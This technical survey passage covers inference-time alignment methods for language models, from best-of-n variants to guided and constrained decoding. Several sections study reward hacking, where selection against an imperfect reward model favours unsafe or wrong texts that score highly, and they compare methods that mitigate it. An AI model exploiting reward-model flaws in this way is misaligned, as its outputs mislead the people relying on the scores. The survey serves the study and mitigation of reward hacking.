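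Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes n itself random. The program draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging over n gives percentile u the density

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the soft target has density proportional to exp(u/β), which is similar in shape to Best-of-Poisson. Khalaf and colleagues find that, at equal average reward, Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats further from the base model than the soft target is. Since μ can be any positive number, the user can also choose strengths between those given by consecutive values of n. In the toy case, μ = 2.63 exactly reproduces the soft target for β = 0.5, using 3.6 draws on average. Exact rejection sampling uses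 only 1.53 draws on average but requires knowing the maximum reward.

The assumption of evenly spread rewards is more restrictive for sampling π* than Khalaf and colleagues suggest. They say it loses little generality, because one can replace each reward by its percentile. But this replacement changes the target, since percentiles don't show how much better one response is than another. Best-of-Poisson would overvalue the middle response in the three-response example for the same reason that best-of-2 does.

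### Why more samples can make the answer worse

So far, "better" has meant a higher score from the reward model. Reward hacking occurs when that score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring of many responses is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high.

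A small change to the toy case shows how this happens. Suppose that one text in a thousand is unsafe but has a quirk that makes the reward model score it slightly above every safe text. Another 39.9% are unsafe with reward 0, and the remaining 60% are safe with reward 1. Best-of-n returns a quirky text whenever it draws one, so the true safe share is 0.999^n − 0.399^n:

| n | Chance of drawing a quirky text | True safe share |
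|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 97.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| 512 | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

For small n, another draw mainly raises the chance of finding a safe text. By n = 8, the draws almost certainly include a safe text, and each further draw mostly raises the chance of finding the quirk. At n = 512, the extra computation has achieved nothing, even though the average score has kept rising and the reward model scores only 0.1% of the base model's texts incorrectly.

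The soft target, by contrast, contains less than 0.2% quirky texts at β = 0.5, and a more accurate sampler only gets closer to that figure. In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the optimisation. Soft best-of-n separates the two, but how well it protects against an error in the reward model depends on the size of that error. If the reward model gave quirky texts a score of 5, they would make up 82% of the soft target. Best-of-4 would still return them only 0.4% of the time, because it ignores how far ahead the top score is.

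*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this rise and fall by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and a separate proxy model to guide the selection. With the amount of training data held constant, the curves changed smoothly enough with the proxy's size to predict the peak gold score.

### What limits any method with an imperfect reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any algorithm could do if it can draw responses from the base model and has access to their probabilities and estimated rewards, but not their true rewards. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. They compare the algorithm's average true reward with that of some better sampler ρ. They measure coverage by C, the average of ρ(y|x)/π0(y|x) over responses drawn from ρ. Rejection sampling depends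 on the maximum of such a ratio, which can be far larger than the average.

They prove that for any algorithm there are cases where it falls short of ρ by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

More computation can't remove this shortfall. If good responses are rare under the base model, a reward model can be accurate on typical text but wrong about those responses, and the error may not show up in ε².

For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

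R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

where R is the upper limit on rewards and n has to be large enough relative to C. The part that shrinks with n reflects the risk that no good response turns up. The part that grows reflects reward hacking, and it follows from the limit on how far best-of-n can move. Since it multiplies the probability of any response by at most n, it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n too. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the true loss grows at this rate, so the decline is not just an artefact of a loose bound.

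Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound shrinks as ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a typical error of 0.001 would give a guaranteed shortfall of 0.01, compared with a lower bound of 0.001. But if the maximum of ρ/π0 is also small, a well-chosen n nearly matches the lower bound. This condition holds when every answer is either right or wrong and the base model is right reasonably often.

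### A more cautious target

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty by a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared deviation of π/π0 from 1 under the base model. The best distribution under this penalty is

π0(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/γ)

where γ is the strength of the penalty (their paper calls it β) and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight of a response now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. The program draws n responses, finds the λ that makes their average weight 1, and then runs rejection sampling with these weights. If it rejects all n candidates, it returns one more ordinary draw.

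With γ = 0.8, the safe share in the original toy case is 0.90 under the χ² target, close to the soft target's 0.917. If the quirky texts are added with a mistaken score of 5, they make up 0.65% of the χ² target, compared with 82% of the soft target. Huang and colleagues give up on sampling π* because it puts too much weight on texts with extreme scores. Their target also takes fewer draws to sample. The number of draws grows roughly as R/γ, while rejection sampling for a KL penalty may need a number exponential in R/β.

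For a suitable γ, the method provably matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n. If performance starts above the guaranteed level, it can still drop, but not below that level.

They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 draws per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The figures give the change in accuracy relative to the base model, in per cent:

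| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +0.87 ± 0.94 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.10 ± 1.08 | +5.61 ± 0.92 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.12 ± 0.95 | +12.03 ± 0.90 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.12 ± 0.96 | +12.44 ± 0.88 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n gave worse answers than no selection, and the new method roughly restored the base model's accuracy. With the two strongest, there was no clear difference. This is weaker support for the new method than the theory might suggest, particularly because the comparison used the best γ for the new method and a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. The paper points out that these tasks have right and wrong answers, the case where theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

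In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute how much the theoretical disadvantage matters. Block also co-authored the earlier paper. The two argue that developers train reward models on comparisons and usually evaluate responses the same way, so the natural measure is how often a response beats an alternative. They measure the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, and they propose a regularised variant that provably avoids it.

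The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Win rate seems reasonable for choosing between two acceptable chat replies. It is less suitable for safety, since a slightly worse reply and a dangerous one both count as one loss.

### Finding the peak, or distrusting unfamiliar text

Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-n and look for the point where increasing n starts to make the responses worse. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a calibration set of responses with both reward-model scores and true scores, which might come from a more expensive judge. It converts the reward-model scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which a small increase would no longer change the average true reward. That setting is n for best-of-n, μ for Best-of-Poisson, or β for soft best-of-n with a fixed n. Calibration happens once, so it adds no computation to later requests.

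The method relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose that responses are bad below the 40th percentile of the reward model's scores, good from there to the 99th, bad again up to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-n then returns a good response 94% of the time at n = 5, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. The theorem needs a further condition, for example that the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. That condition may often hold, but one can't confirm it from a calibration set with few extreme scores.

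In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and made the reward misleading for the highest-scoring ones. When the reward was misleading for the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a calibrated β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once there were about 50 draws. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, AlpacaRM, with up to 25% of the labels wrong. In that test, choosing the right setting avoided the decline. When a reward model always contradicted AlpacaRM, the best choice was not to use it. AlpacaRM served as the truth in this test, so the results don't show how well the method would track human judgement.

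In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the score of responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base model. The network predicts poorly on text unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward and return the response with the highest adjusted score. Training requires prompts, sampled responses and access to the reward model's internals, but no human labels.

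They tested this method, called caution, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The predictor saw only GSM8K prompts in training. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
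| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Caution improved accuracy on all three sets, even compared with best-of-n at its best n. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked even better, so much of the benefit came from choosing typical responses. Formatting may explain part of this benefit. In Yu and colleagues' example, the top-scoring response was long, wrong and lacked the required answer format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct response in that format. Choosing a typical response is sensible when the base model is usually right, but the same penalty could discard an unusual response that is better than the rest.

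They also found that a more accurate predictor can work less well, because it learns to predict unfamiliar text too. They criticise the χ² method as overly conservative because it penalises every departure from the base model, even where the reward model is unlikely to be wrong.

The three methods require different knowledge in advance:

| Method | Needed in advance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | Upper limit on rewards; penalty strength γ | Mathematics and science questions, four reward models |
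| HedgeTune | True scores for a calibration set | Summaries and instruction-following, mostly with model-generated "true" scores |
| Caution | Typical prompts; the reward model's internal features; penalty weight | Mathematics and reasoning questions, n up to 512 |

Only HedgeTune requires true scores as an input, but the other methods still need at least some answers of known quality to find a good value for γ or the weight of the caution penalty. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) likewise calibrate the weights they use to combine several reward models, and report less reward hacking without a loss of alignment performance.

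Developers can also improve the reward model by training it on more comparisons, though the returns diminish. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gain in gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each model. The gain was approximately linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. M grows 500-fold over that range, but √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

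## How does weighted decoding change the choice of the next word?

Weighted decoding adds a bonus or a penalty to the score of each candidate for the next word before the program picks one. Rejection sampling and best-of-n instead choose among outputs that the base model has already generated as usual. Weighted decoding requires access to the model's token probabilities, but no further training.

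### A bonus or a penalty for each word

Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used the rule in a program that writes poems. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, later stated it in a more general form. A candidate yt for the next word gets the score

score(y<t) + log π0(yt|x, y<t) + Σ wi · fi(yt; x, y<t)

Here y<t is the text so far, and score(y<t) is the score it has accumulated. Each feature fi gives the candidate word a number, such as 1 for a swear word and 0 for any other word. The weight wi sets how much the feature counts, and a negative weight lowers the score of words that have it.

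In Hafez, a separate component enforced metre and rhyme, while users controlled style with sliders for features such as repetition, alliteration, word length, swearing and sentiment. They could also list words to encourage or ban, which got weights of 5 and −5. In 71% of 62 test sessions, users rated at least one adjusted poem above the default one. This test was lenient because each user tried at least five adjustments. When 18 other people compared the default poems with the reported favourites, they agreed with the original ranking 72% of the time.

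If the program samples the next word, it turns the scores back into probabilities. Adding s to a word's log-probability multiplies its probability by exp(s), and the program then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The accumulated score is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. A weight of 5 multiplies a word's odds by about 148, which raises a probability of 1% to 60%. A weight of −5 lowers a probability of 90% to 5.7%, so the word still appears occasionally. Banning a word completely requires a weight of −∞, which makes the factor zero.

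For a one-word response, this is exactly the soft target, with the weighted sum of features in place of r/β. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. For longer responses, the result depends on whether the program samples or searches.

### Searching with the same scores

Both Hafez and the chatbot by See and colleagues used beam search, which *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) describes as a pruned breadth-first search for the most probable sequence. The program keeps the k best partial responses, extends each by one word, and again keeps the k best. A widely used version stops as soon as it has k finished responses and returns the best one, so it can miss a better response that was still unfinished.

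With weighted decoding, a finished response has the total score

log π0(y|x) + Σt Σi wi · fi(yt; x, y<t)

Up to a constant, this is the logarithm of the soft target for β = 1 and a reward equal to the sum of all the word scores. Beam search therefore looks for the single most probable response under a genuine posterior. It returns the same response every time, so it doesn't sample from that posterior. In the toy case, with unsafe endings banned and k = 2, it returns "A, safe ending", because its base probability of 0.45 is higher than the 0.15 of "B, safe ending". A sampler follows only one response, so it doesn't compare the two.

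### Four controls for a chatbot

See and colleagues studied which properties of a chatbot make people enjoy talking to it. Their model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before today's language models. They trained it on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a set of conversations between crowdworkers who each play an invented character. The model generated replies using beam search with a beam width of 20. They tried to control four attributes: repetition, specificity, relatedness to the partner's last message, and how often the chatbot asks questions.

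For specificity, the feature was a word's rarity in the training responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a user wrote that they were studying law, the uncontrolled model's reply was "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A weight of 3 added "How long have you been studying?" At a weight of 7, the reply was about having majored in a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it was a string of unrelated fragments from several languages.

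The size of the bonus explains the collapse. At weight 3, the rarest word gains a factor of at most 20 over the most common one, so a rare word still has to be fairly plausible to be chosen. At weight 10, the factor is about 22,000, which lets a word with a probability of 1 in 20,000 outscore one that was almost certain.

The question feature gave a bonus to the question mark and to a list of words such as "how", "what" and "who". A positive weight could produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?" A negative weight discouraged even statements that contain one of these words, such as "I'm learning how to knit". The relatedness feature measured how similar a word's meaning was to that of the partner's message. When asked about going out for coffee, the chatbot gave a sensible reply mentioning Starbucks at weight 5, but listed drinks at weight 11.

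See and colleagues compared weighted decoding with conditional training, a form of fine-tuning. In conditional training, they labelled each training response with its level of an attribute and gave the model that label as an extra input. A user can then set the label to control the attribute. This gave mostly well-formed replies and precise control over questions, since the label recorded whether the whole message contained a question mark. But the model learned only a very weak link between the label and relatedness, and the data had too few repetitive responses for it to learn about repetition. Weighted decoding needs no examples and can force any feature that a program can compute, but a strong weight pushes the text away from what the model would normally write.

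The controls could also interfere with each other. With conditional training set to produce only questions, a penalty on repeated word pairs cut the share of messages containing a question to 80%, because it also penalised pairs like "do you" and "what is". See and colleagues then applied the penalty only when ranking the finished candidates, instead of during the search. This raised the share to 99.5% but also increased repetition.

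In the main evaluation, crowdworkers talked to one of 28 versions of the chatbot for six turns and rated it on eight aspects. More than 100 people rated each version, and the scores below include an adjustment for strict and lenient raters:

| Version | Engaging (1–4) | Makes sense (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no control | 2.29 | 3.35 |
| Repetition control | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Same, rare-word weight 4 | 2.96 | 3.54 |
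| Same, rare-word weight 8 | 2.39 | 2.87 |
| Same, rare words by conditional training | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| Same, questions by conditional training | 2.99 | 3.47 |
| Human partner | 3.04 | 3.68 |

Most of the improvement came from weighted decoding's penalty on repetition. In the uncontrolled chatbot's messages, 47% of word pairs had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% in human conversations. The penalty brought the chatbot's rate below 1%. Rare words raised the score by a further 0.14, which could be noise because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.1. In a separate test, though, people found the version with weight 4 more interesting than the one with repetition control alone in 75.5% of comparisons. Controlling relatedness didn't help at any weight.

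The chatbot is primitive by current standards, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. (Weighted decoding also served as a baseline for PPLM.) The failures at high weights are more instructive, and they come mainly from the target posterior. A reward for question words favours strings of question words, so even a perfect sampler for that posterior would produce them. A better reward would fix this, but sampling with word scores has a second flaw that would remain even with the right reward.

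### The exact rule for the next word

The correct probability of each next word follows from the definition of π*. Write W(x,y) for the weight that the target gives a finished response, which is b(x,y) for the hard target and exp(r(x,y)/β) for the soft one. The look-ahead value of a partial response y≤t, meaning the first t tokens, is the average weight of the responses that the base model would make of it:

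V(x, y≤t) = E[ W(x,y) | y≤t ]

For the hard target, V is the probability that the finished response will be acceptable. V equals Z before the first token and W once the response is finished.

To find how often π* begins with y≤t, add up π0(y|x) · W(x,y) / Z over all responses with that beginning:

π*(y≤t|x) = π0(y≤t|x) · V(x, y≤t) / Z

Dividing this by the same expression for one token fewer gives the probability of the next token:

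π*(yt|x, y<t) = π0(yt|x, y<t) · V(x, y≤t) / V(x, y<t)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program multiplies each candidate's base probability by its V, rescales, and samples. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response cancels every V except the first and last, which leaves the target, π0(y|x) · W(x,y) / Z.

Rohatgi and colleagues state this rule for any weight. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the hard-constraint case from Bayes' rule, for programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar.

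The exact rule is a case of weighted decoding, with log V as the only feature and a weight of 1. Hafez and See and colleagues' chatbot fall short of the exact rule because their features describe a word and the text before it, whereas V depends on what is likely to come after.

In the toy case, suppose the program bans the unsafe ending. Neither first word is unsafe, so the ban has no effect on the first choice:

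| First word | Base probability | V | Base × V | Exact rule | Ban on unsafe endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The ban gives the same distribution as redrawing only the ending in rejection sampling, which lies 0.14 nats from the hard target.

The soft target has the same problem. With β = 0.5, V is 6.75 after A and 2.92 after B, so the exact rule chooses A 70% of the time and 91.7% of all texts are safe. Adding 2, the reward divided by β, to the score of safe endings leaves A and B equally likely, and only 87.3% of texts are safe. A higher score for safe endings would raise that share, but no score on the ending can change the odds of the first word. A bonus of log 3 for A would correct the first choice for the hard target, but calculating it requires V, which for that target is how often each word leads to a safe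 ending.

### How a ban distorts everything else

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a general expression for this distortion. Let αt be the total probability that the base model gives to the permitted tokens at step t. A ban multiplies the base probability of each valid response by

1 / (α1 · α2 · … · αT)

In the toy case, this factor is 1/0.9 = 1.11 for "A, safe ending" and 1/0.3 = 3.33 for "B, safe ending". The hard target multiplies both by 1/0.6 = 1.67. So a ban gives the largest boost to the responses where the base model was most likely to break the rule along the way.

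The error can be very large. Özgü and colleagues use the example of a model that writes five random binary digits, under a rule that permits only 00000 and strings that start with 1. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. A program that bans invalid digits still picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for the first digit. If it picks 0, the remaining digits must also be 0, so it produces 00000 half the time. With strings of twenty digits, it would still produce all zeros half the time, although the correct rate is about once in 524,000 draws.

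Such bans are widely used. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that production systems, including OpenAI's API, use constrained decoding to produce machine-readable formats such as JSON. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that finished outputs are then always valid, but their distribution generally differs from the base model's distribution conditioned on validity. On grammars for logical expressions and database queries, Özgü and colleagues' learned estimate of V cut the KL divergence, on average, to a quarter or a fifth of its value under banning.

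An output must also finish to be valid. A model can keep opening permitted brackets and reach the length limit before closing them. In Dang and colleagues' test with JSON function calls and a limit of 128 tokens, about 5% of outputs were invalid, even with 16 partial responses running in parallel. They fixed this by also banning every token that leaves no room for a valid finish. All outputs were then valid, and generation took 10% longer than with no constraint, compared with 8% for the ordinary ban. The stricter ban removes the candidates whose V is exactly zero, given the length limit. It still treats a candidate with a one-in-a-million chance of a valid finish the same as one that is almost certain to succeed.

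Word bans in ordinary prose distort the text in the same way. Rohatgi and colleagues had a small language model write English text without the letter "e". A ban allows the model to write "a glass of", and only then rules out "beer", "wine" and "water". The exact rule would have made that phrase less likely. A method that could delete earlier tokens wrote more coherent sentences than the ban, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

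*Constrained Decoding* (2026) defends bans on different grounds, arguing that banning invalid tokens in the final answer generally improves performance if the model's reasoning is held fixed. This is plausible because every αt in the expression above is at most 1, so a ban can never lower the probability of a valid response, and a correct answer is normally valid. But that compares the ban with no intervention, and the posterior can do better or worse than the ban. If "A, safe ending" is the correct answer in the toy case, its probability is 45% under the base model, 50% under the ban and 75% under the posterior. If "B, safe ending" is correct, the figures are 15%, 50% and 25%. A ban can therefore improve answers without sampling from π*.

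A ban replaces V with 1 for permitted candidates and 0 for the others. This gives the same result as the exact rule if all permitted candidates at each step have the same V, as in the earlier example where each of 500 tokens passed independently with probability 0.99. Permitted candidates rarely have the same V in language, because one word usually makes some continuations more likely than others.

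### What the exact rule would save

With the true V, a program could write one response from start to finish and never discard it. Compared with rejection sampling, this can save an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the length of the response. The number of attempts rejection sampling needs depends on the ratio π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) for whole responses, which is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose that each of 500 tokens passes a test independently with probability one half. If the program tests only complete responses, it needs an average of 2^500 attempts, or about 10^150, to get one that passes. If it tests each token and redraws the ones that fail before moving on, it needs an average of two draws per token, or 1,000 in total, because the draws for each step add up instead of multiplying.

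In that example, V is the same for all permitted tokens, so the program doesn't need its value. In general it does, and according to Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis, the computation required then grows roughly as the number of steps times the largest ratio at any single step. A program can also avoid rejection by computing V for every candidate token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 500, that requires 25 million evaluations of V, which is feasible only if each one takes very little computation.

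Computing V includes the hard part of the original problem, computing Z, because V equals Z before the first token. Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing V exactly is typically intractable. One could estimate it by having the base model finish a partial response many times and averaging the weights of the completed responses. But if only one ending in a million is acceptable, this takes millions of endings for each candidate token at each step. Practical methods instead train a model to predict V from the text so far.

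## How can the next word be scored by what is likely to follow?

A learned guide G can stand in for V in the exact rule:

π(yt|x, y<t) ∝ π0(yt|x, y<t) · G(x, y≤t)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If G equals V, this samples exactly from π*. The methods below differ in what G estimates and which texts they train it on.

### A classifier trained on beginnings

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have a desired property. Yang and Klein start with finished texts that have yes-or-no labels, then give every prefix of each text the label of the whole. The classifier's output is G.

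The labels are useful even though an unsafe text may begin harmlessly. The training set contains many texts with similar beginnings, and the best possible prediction is the share of them that end well. In the toy case, that share is 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B, which are the values of V for the hard target. The shares match V only if the training texts come from the base model. If they come from somewhere else, the classifier learns how texts from that source tend to end.

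Yang and Klein tested their program on completing rhyming couplets. Given the first line of a couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, it had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. The base model was GPT2-Medium, and the training data were ten million passages it had generated. Three classifiers each predicted one requirement, and the program multiplied their outputs. It met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model. The rule-based checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. In one example, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the program wrote "pretty", which put "clear" on the tenth.

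With the exact V, every line would have succeeded, because the program would never choose a token that rules out success. The 56% failure rate is therefore due to the gap between the guide and V. Yang and Klein blame errors in the classifiers and scoring only the 200 most probable tokens. Multiplying the outputs also assumes that the requirements are independent. If half of the possible endings rhyme and half keep the metre, multiplying gives a quarter, but the true share that does both could be anything from zero to a half.

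### Two language models instead of a classifier

An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a small language model as the classifier. They train it on labelled texts with the label as an extra input, so it can predict the next token of a good text or of a bad one. Let q+ and q− be the probabilities it gives under the two labels, and let p be the share of good texts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text belongs to the good class:

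G(y≤t) = p · q+(y≤t) / ( p · q+(y≤t) + (1 − p) · q−(y≤t) )

A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary in one pass, so two passes, one per label, are enough to score every candidate word. Dividing one label's probabilities by the other's also reduces the effect of patterns that the two classes share. For example, a model trained on film reviews gives words such as "cinematic" a high probability under both labels, and the division largely cancels this effect.

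G would again equal V if the model of the base model's own texts were perfect. In the toy case, 75% of safe texts and 12.5% of unsafe texts start with A, so with p = 0.6 the formula gives 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B.

Krause and colleagues depart from this ideal in several ways. They train on texts such as film reviews instead of the base model's output. They can set p to a half, which would raise the chance of starting with A from 75% to 79% in the toy case. They also raise q+ and q− to a power proportional to 1/t, where t is the length so far, because this worked better for texts of varying length. This scaling also makes the guide less responsive as the text grows, so a suspicious word affects the odds 25 times less at position 100 than at position 4. Finally, they raise G to a power ω greater than 1 to steer more strongly.

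Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate language models. They fine-tune an expert on desirable text and an anti-expert on undesirable text. A language model's raw score for a token is called a logit, and the program adds the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's:

logit(yt) + α · ( logit+(yt) − logit−(yt) )

This is the same as setting G to (q+/q−)^α, where q+ and q− are now the probabilities of the next token alone. The program considers only the base model's most probable tokens, to keep out implausible words.

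DExperts would not match the exact rule even if both its models were perfect. The exact rule uses V, but by Bayes' rule the ratio q+/q− is proportional to V/(1 − V), the odds of a good ending. In the toy case, V is three times as high after A as after B, but the odds are 21 times as high, so DExperts with α = 1 would start with A 95% of the time instead of 75%. The two rules nearly agree when good endings are rare but differ greatly when good endings are common, as they usually are in detoxification. If one word leads to acceptable text 99.9% of the time and another 99% of the time, the exact rule hardly distinguishes them, while DExperts with α = 1 favours the safer word by ten to one. This may help it avoid toxic text, but it also moves the output further from the base model than the hard target requires.

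Liu and colleagues also steered the sentiment of GPT-2 Large, using about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews. They tested prompts that the base model continued positively about half the time. An automatic classifier judged the results, and perplexity measured how improbable the text was under another language model (lower means more fluent):

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
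|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 29 |
| Positive expert alone | 80% | 64 |
| GeDi | 86% | 58 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94% | 46 |

DExperts did better than its expert alone on both measures, probably because the subtraction removes much of the film-review style. With prompts that the base model always continued negatively, DExperts reached only 36%, while the expert alone reached 44%.

### Expected reward and expected weight

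A graded reward has no good and bad class to tell apart. *Controlled Decoding*, the usual short name for the method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), instead trains a network to predict the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, the base model writes complete responses and a reward model scores them. Training then minimises the squared difference between the final reward and the prediction at each point in the response. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so the network learns

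U(x, y≤t) = E[ r(x,y) | y≤t ]

This is the expected reward if the base model finishes the response. The program sets G to exp(U/β).

Another version, often called CD-Q, trains each prediction towards the average of the network's predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only the prediction at the last token is trained on the actual reward. This avoids relying on a single random ending for each prediction, but training requires the base model's token probabilities.

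Neither version estimates the V of the soft target, which is the expected value of exp(r/β). Taking the average first and the exponential afterwards gives a different number, because

β · log V ≥ U

with equality only if every ending has the same reward. When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the gap is about the variance of the reward divided by 2β.

The gap can reverse a choice. Suppose that one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to 0. The first has the higher expected reward, and with β = 0.1 Controlled Decoding gives it 2.7 times the weight of the second. The exact rule instead gives the second 59 times the weight of the first, because it accounts for the program steering later tokens too. That steering makes the good ending likely, even though the base model alone would write it only 40% of the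 time. Controlled Decoding's factor, exp(U/β), would be optimal if the program steered only this one token and left the rest to the base model.

Learning U still has practical advantages. One network works for every β, whereas V changes with β. V is also harder to learn, because at low β a few responses with very large weights would dominate training.

### Judging an unfinished answer

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, does without a trained look-ahead. The program appends a candidate token to the text so far, gives the result to an ordinary reward model, and sets

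G(x, y≤t) = exp( r(x, y≤t) / β )

The reward model was trained only on comparisons of finished responses, so the training loss does not constrain its scores for unfinished ones. For example, an answer that states a myth before correcting it may look like misinformation halfway through. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an end marker after each candidate before scoring it. The score then measures how good the response would be if it stopped there, whereas V depends on how the response is likely to continue.

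Rashid's University of Waterloo thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), addresses this fault. It concludes that stable reward-guided decoding requires carefully designed token-level reward models, and proposes two methods, PARGS and FaRMA. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they differ. PARGS trains a reward model on pairs of partial responses, giving each partial response the preference label of the full response. FaRMA scores a partial response by its best possible completion and makes far fewer calls to the reward model.

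Chittepu and colleagues object that the label of a full response may not fit its prefix. That is true of any single example, but FUDGE relies on the same kind of label, and the errors average out with enough responses from the base model. Even then, the average label measures how often a prefix leads to a preferred response rather than V.

The toy case with the soft target shows how the guides differ when each learns its quantity perfectly. Safe texts have reward 1 and unsafe texts have reward 0. The calculation for PARGS assumes that the training pairs come from the base model and that annotators choose each response with the probability implied by the rewards.

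| What the guide estimates | Starts with A, β = 0.5 | Starts with A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weight V (exact) | 70% | 75% |
| Expected reward (Controlled Decoding) | 77% | 99.8% |
| Preference between beginnings (PARGS) | 76% | 99.7% |
| Reward of the best completion (FaRMA) | 50% | 50% |

Scoring by expected reward comes close to the exact rule at the higher temperature but nearly eliminates B at the lower one. Scoring by the best completion ignores how likely that completion is, so A and B get the same score. ARGS has no row because its score for A or B alone could be anything.

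### The cost of each token

| Method | Extra computation per token | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | A small classifier for each candidate | 200 |
| GeDi | Two passes through a small language model | Whole vocabulary |
| DExperts | One pass each through the expert and the anti-expert | The base model's most probable tokens |
| Controlled Decoding | A value network, run for each candidate or once for all | Varies with the implementation |
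| ARGS and PARGS | A reward model for each candidate | Usually 10 to 50 |
| FaRMA | One pass for all candidates | Up to the whole vocabulary |

Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on its own and 0.095 seconds with a guide of 345 million parameters. ARGS is much slower relative to its base model, because reward models are often as large as the language model they guide. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 29.5 seconds per response with ten candidates and 54.7 seconds with twenty, with no gain in reward from the extra candidates.

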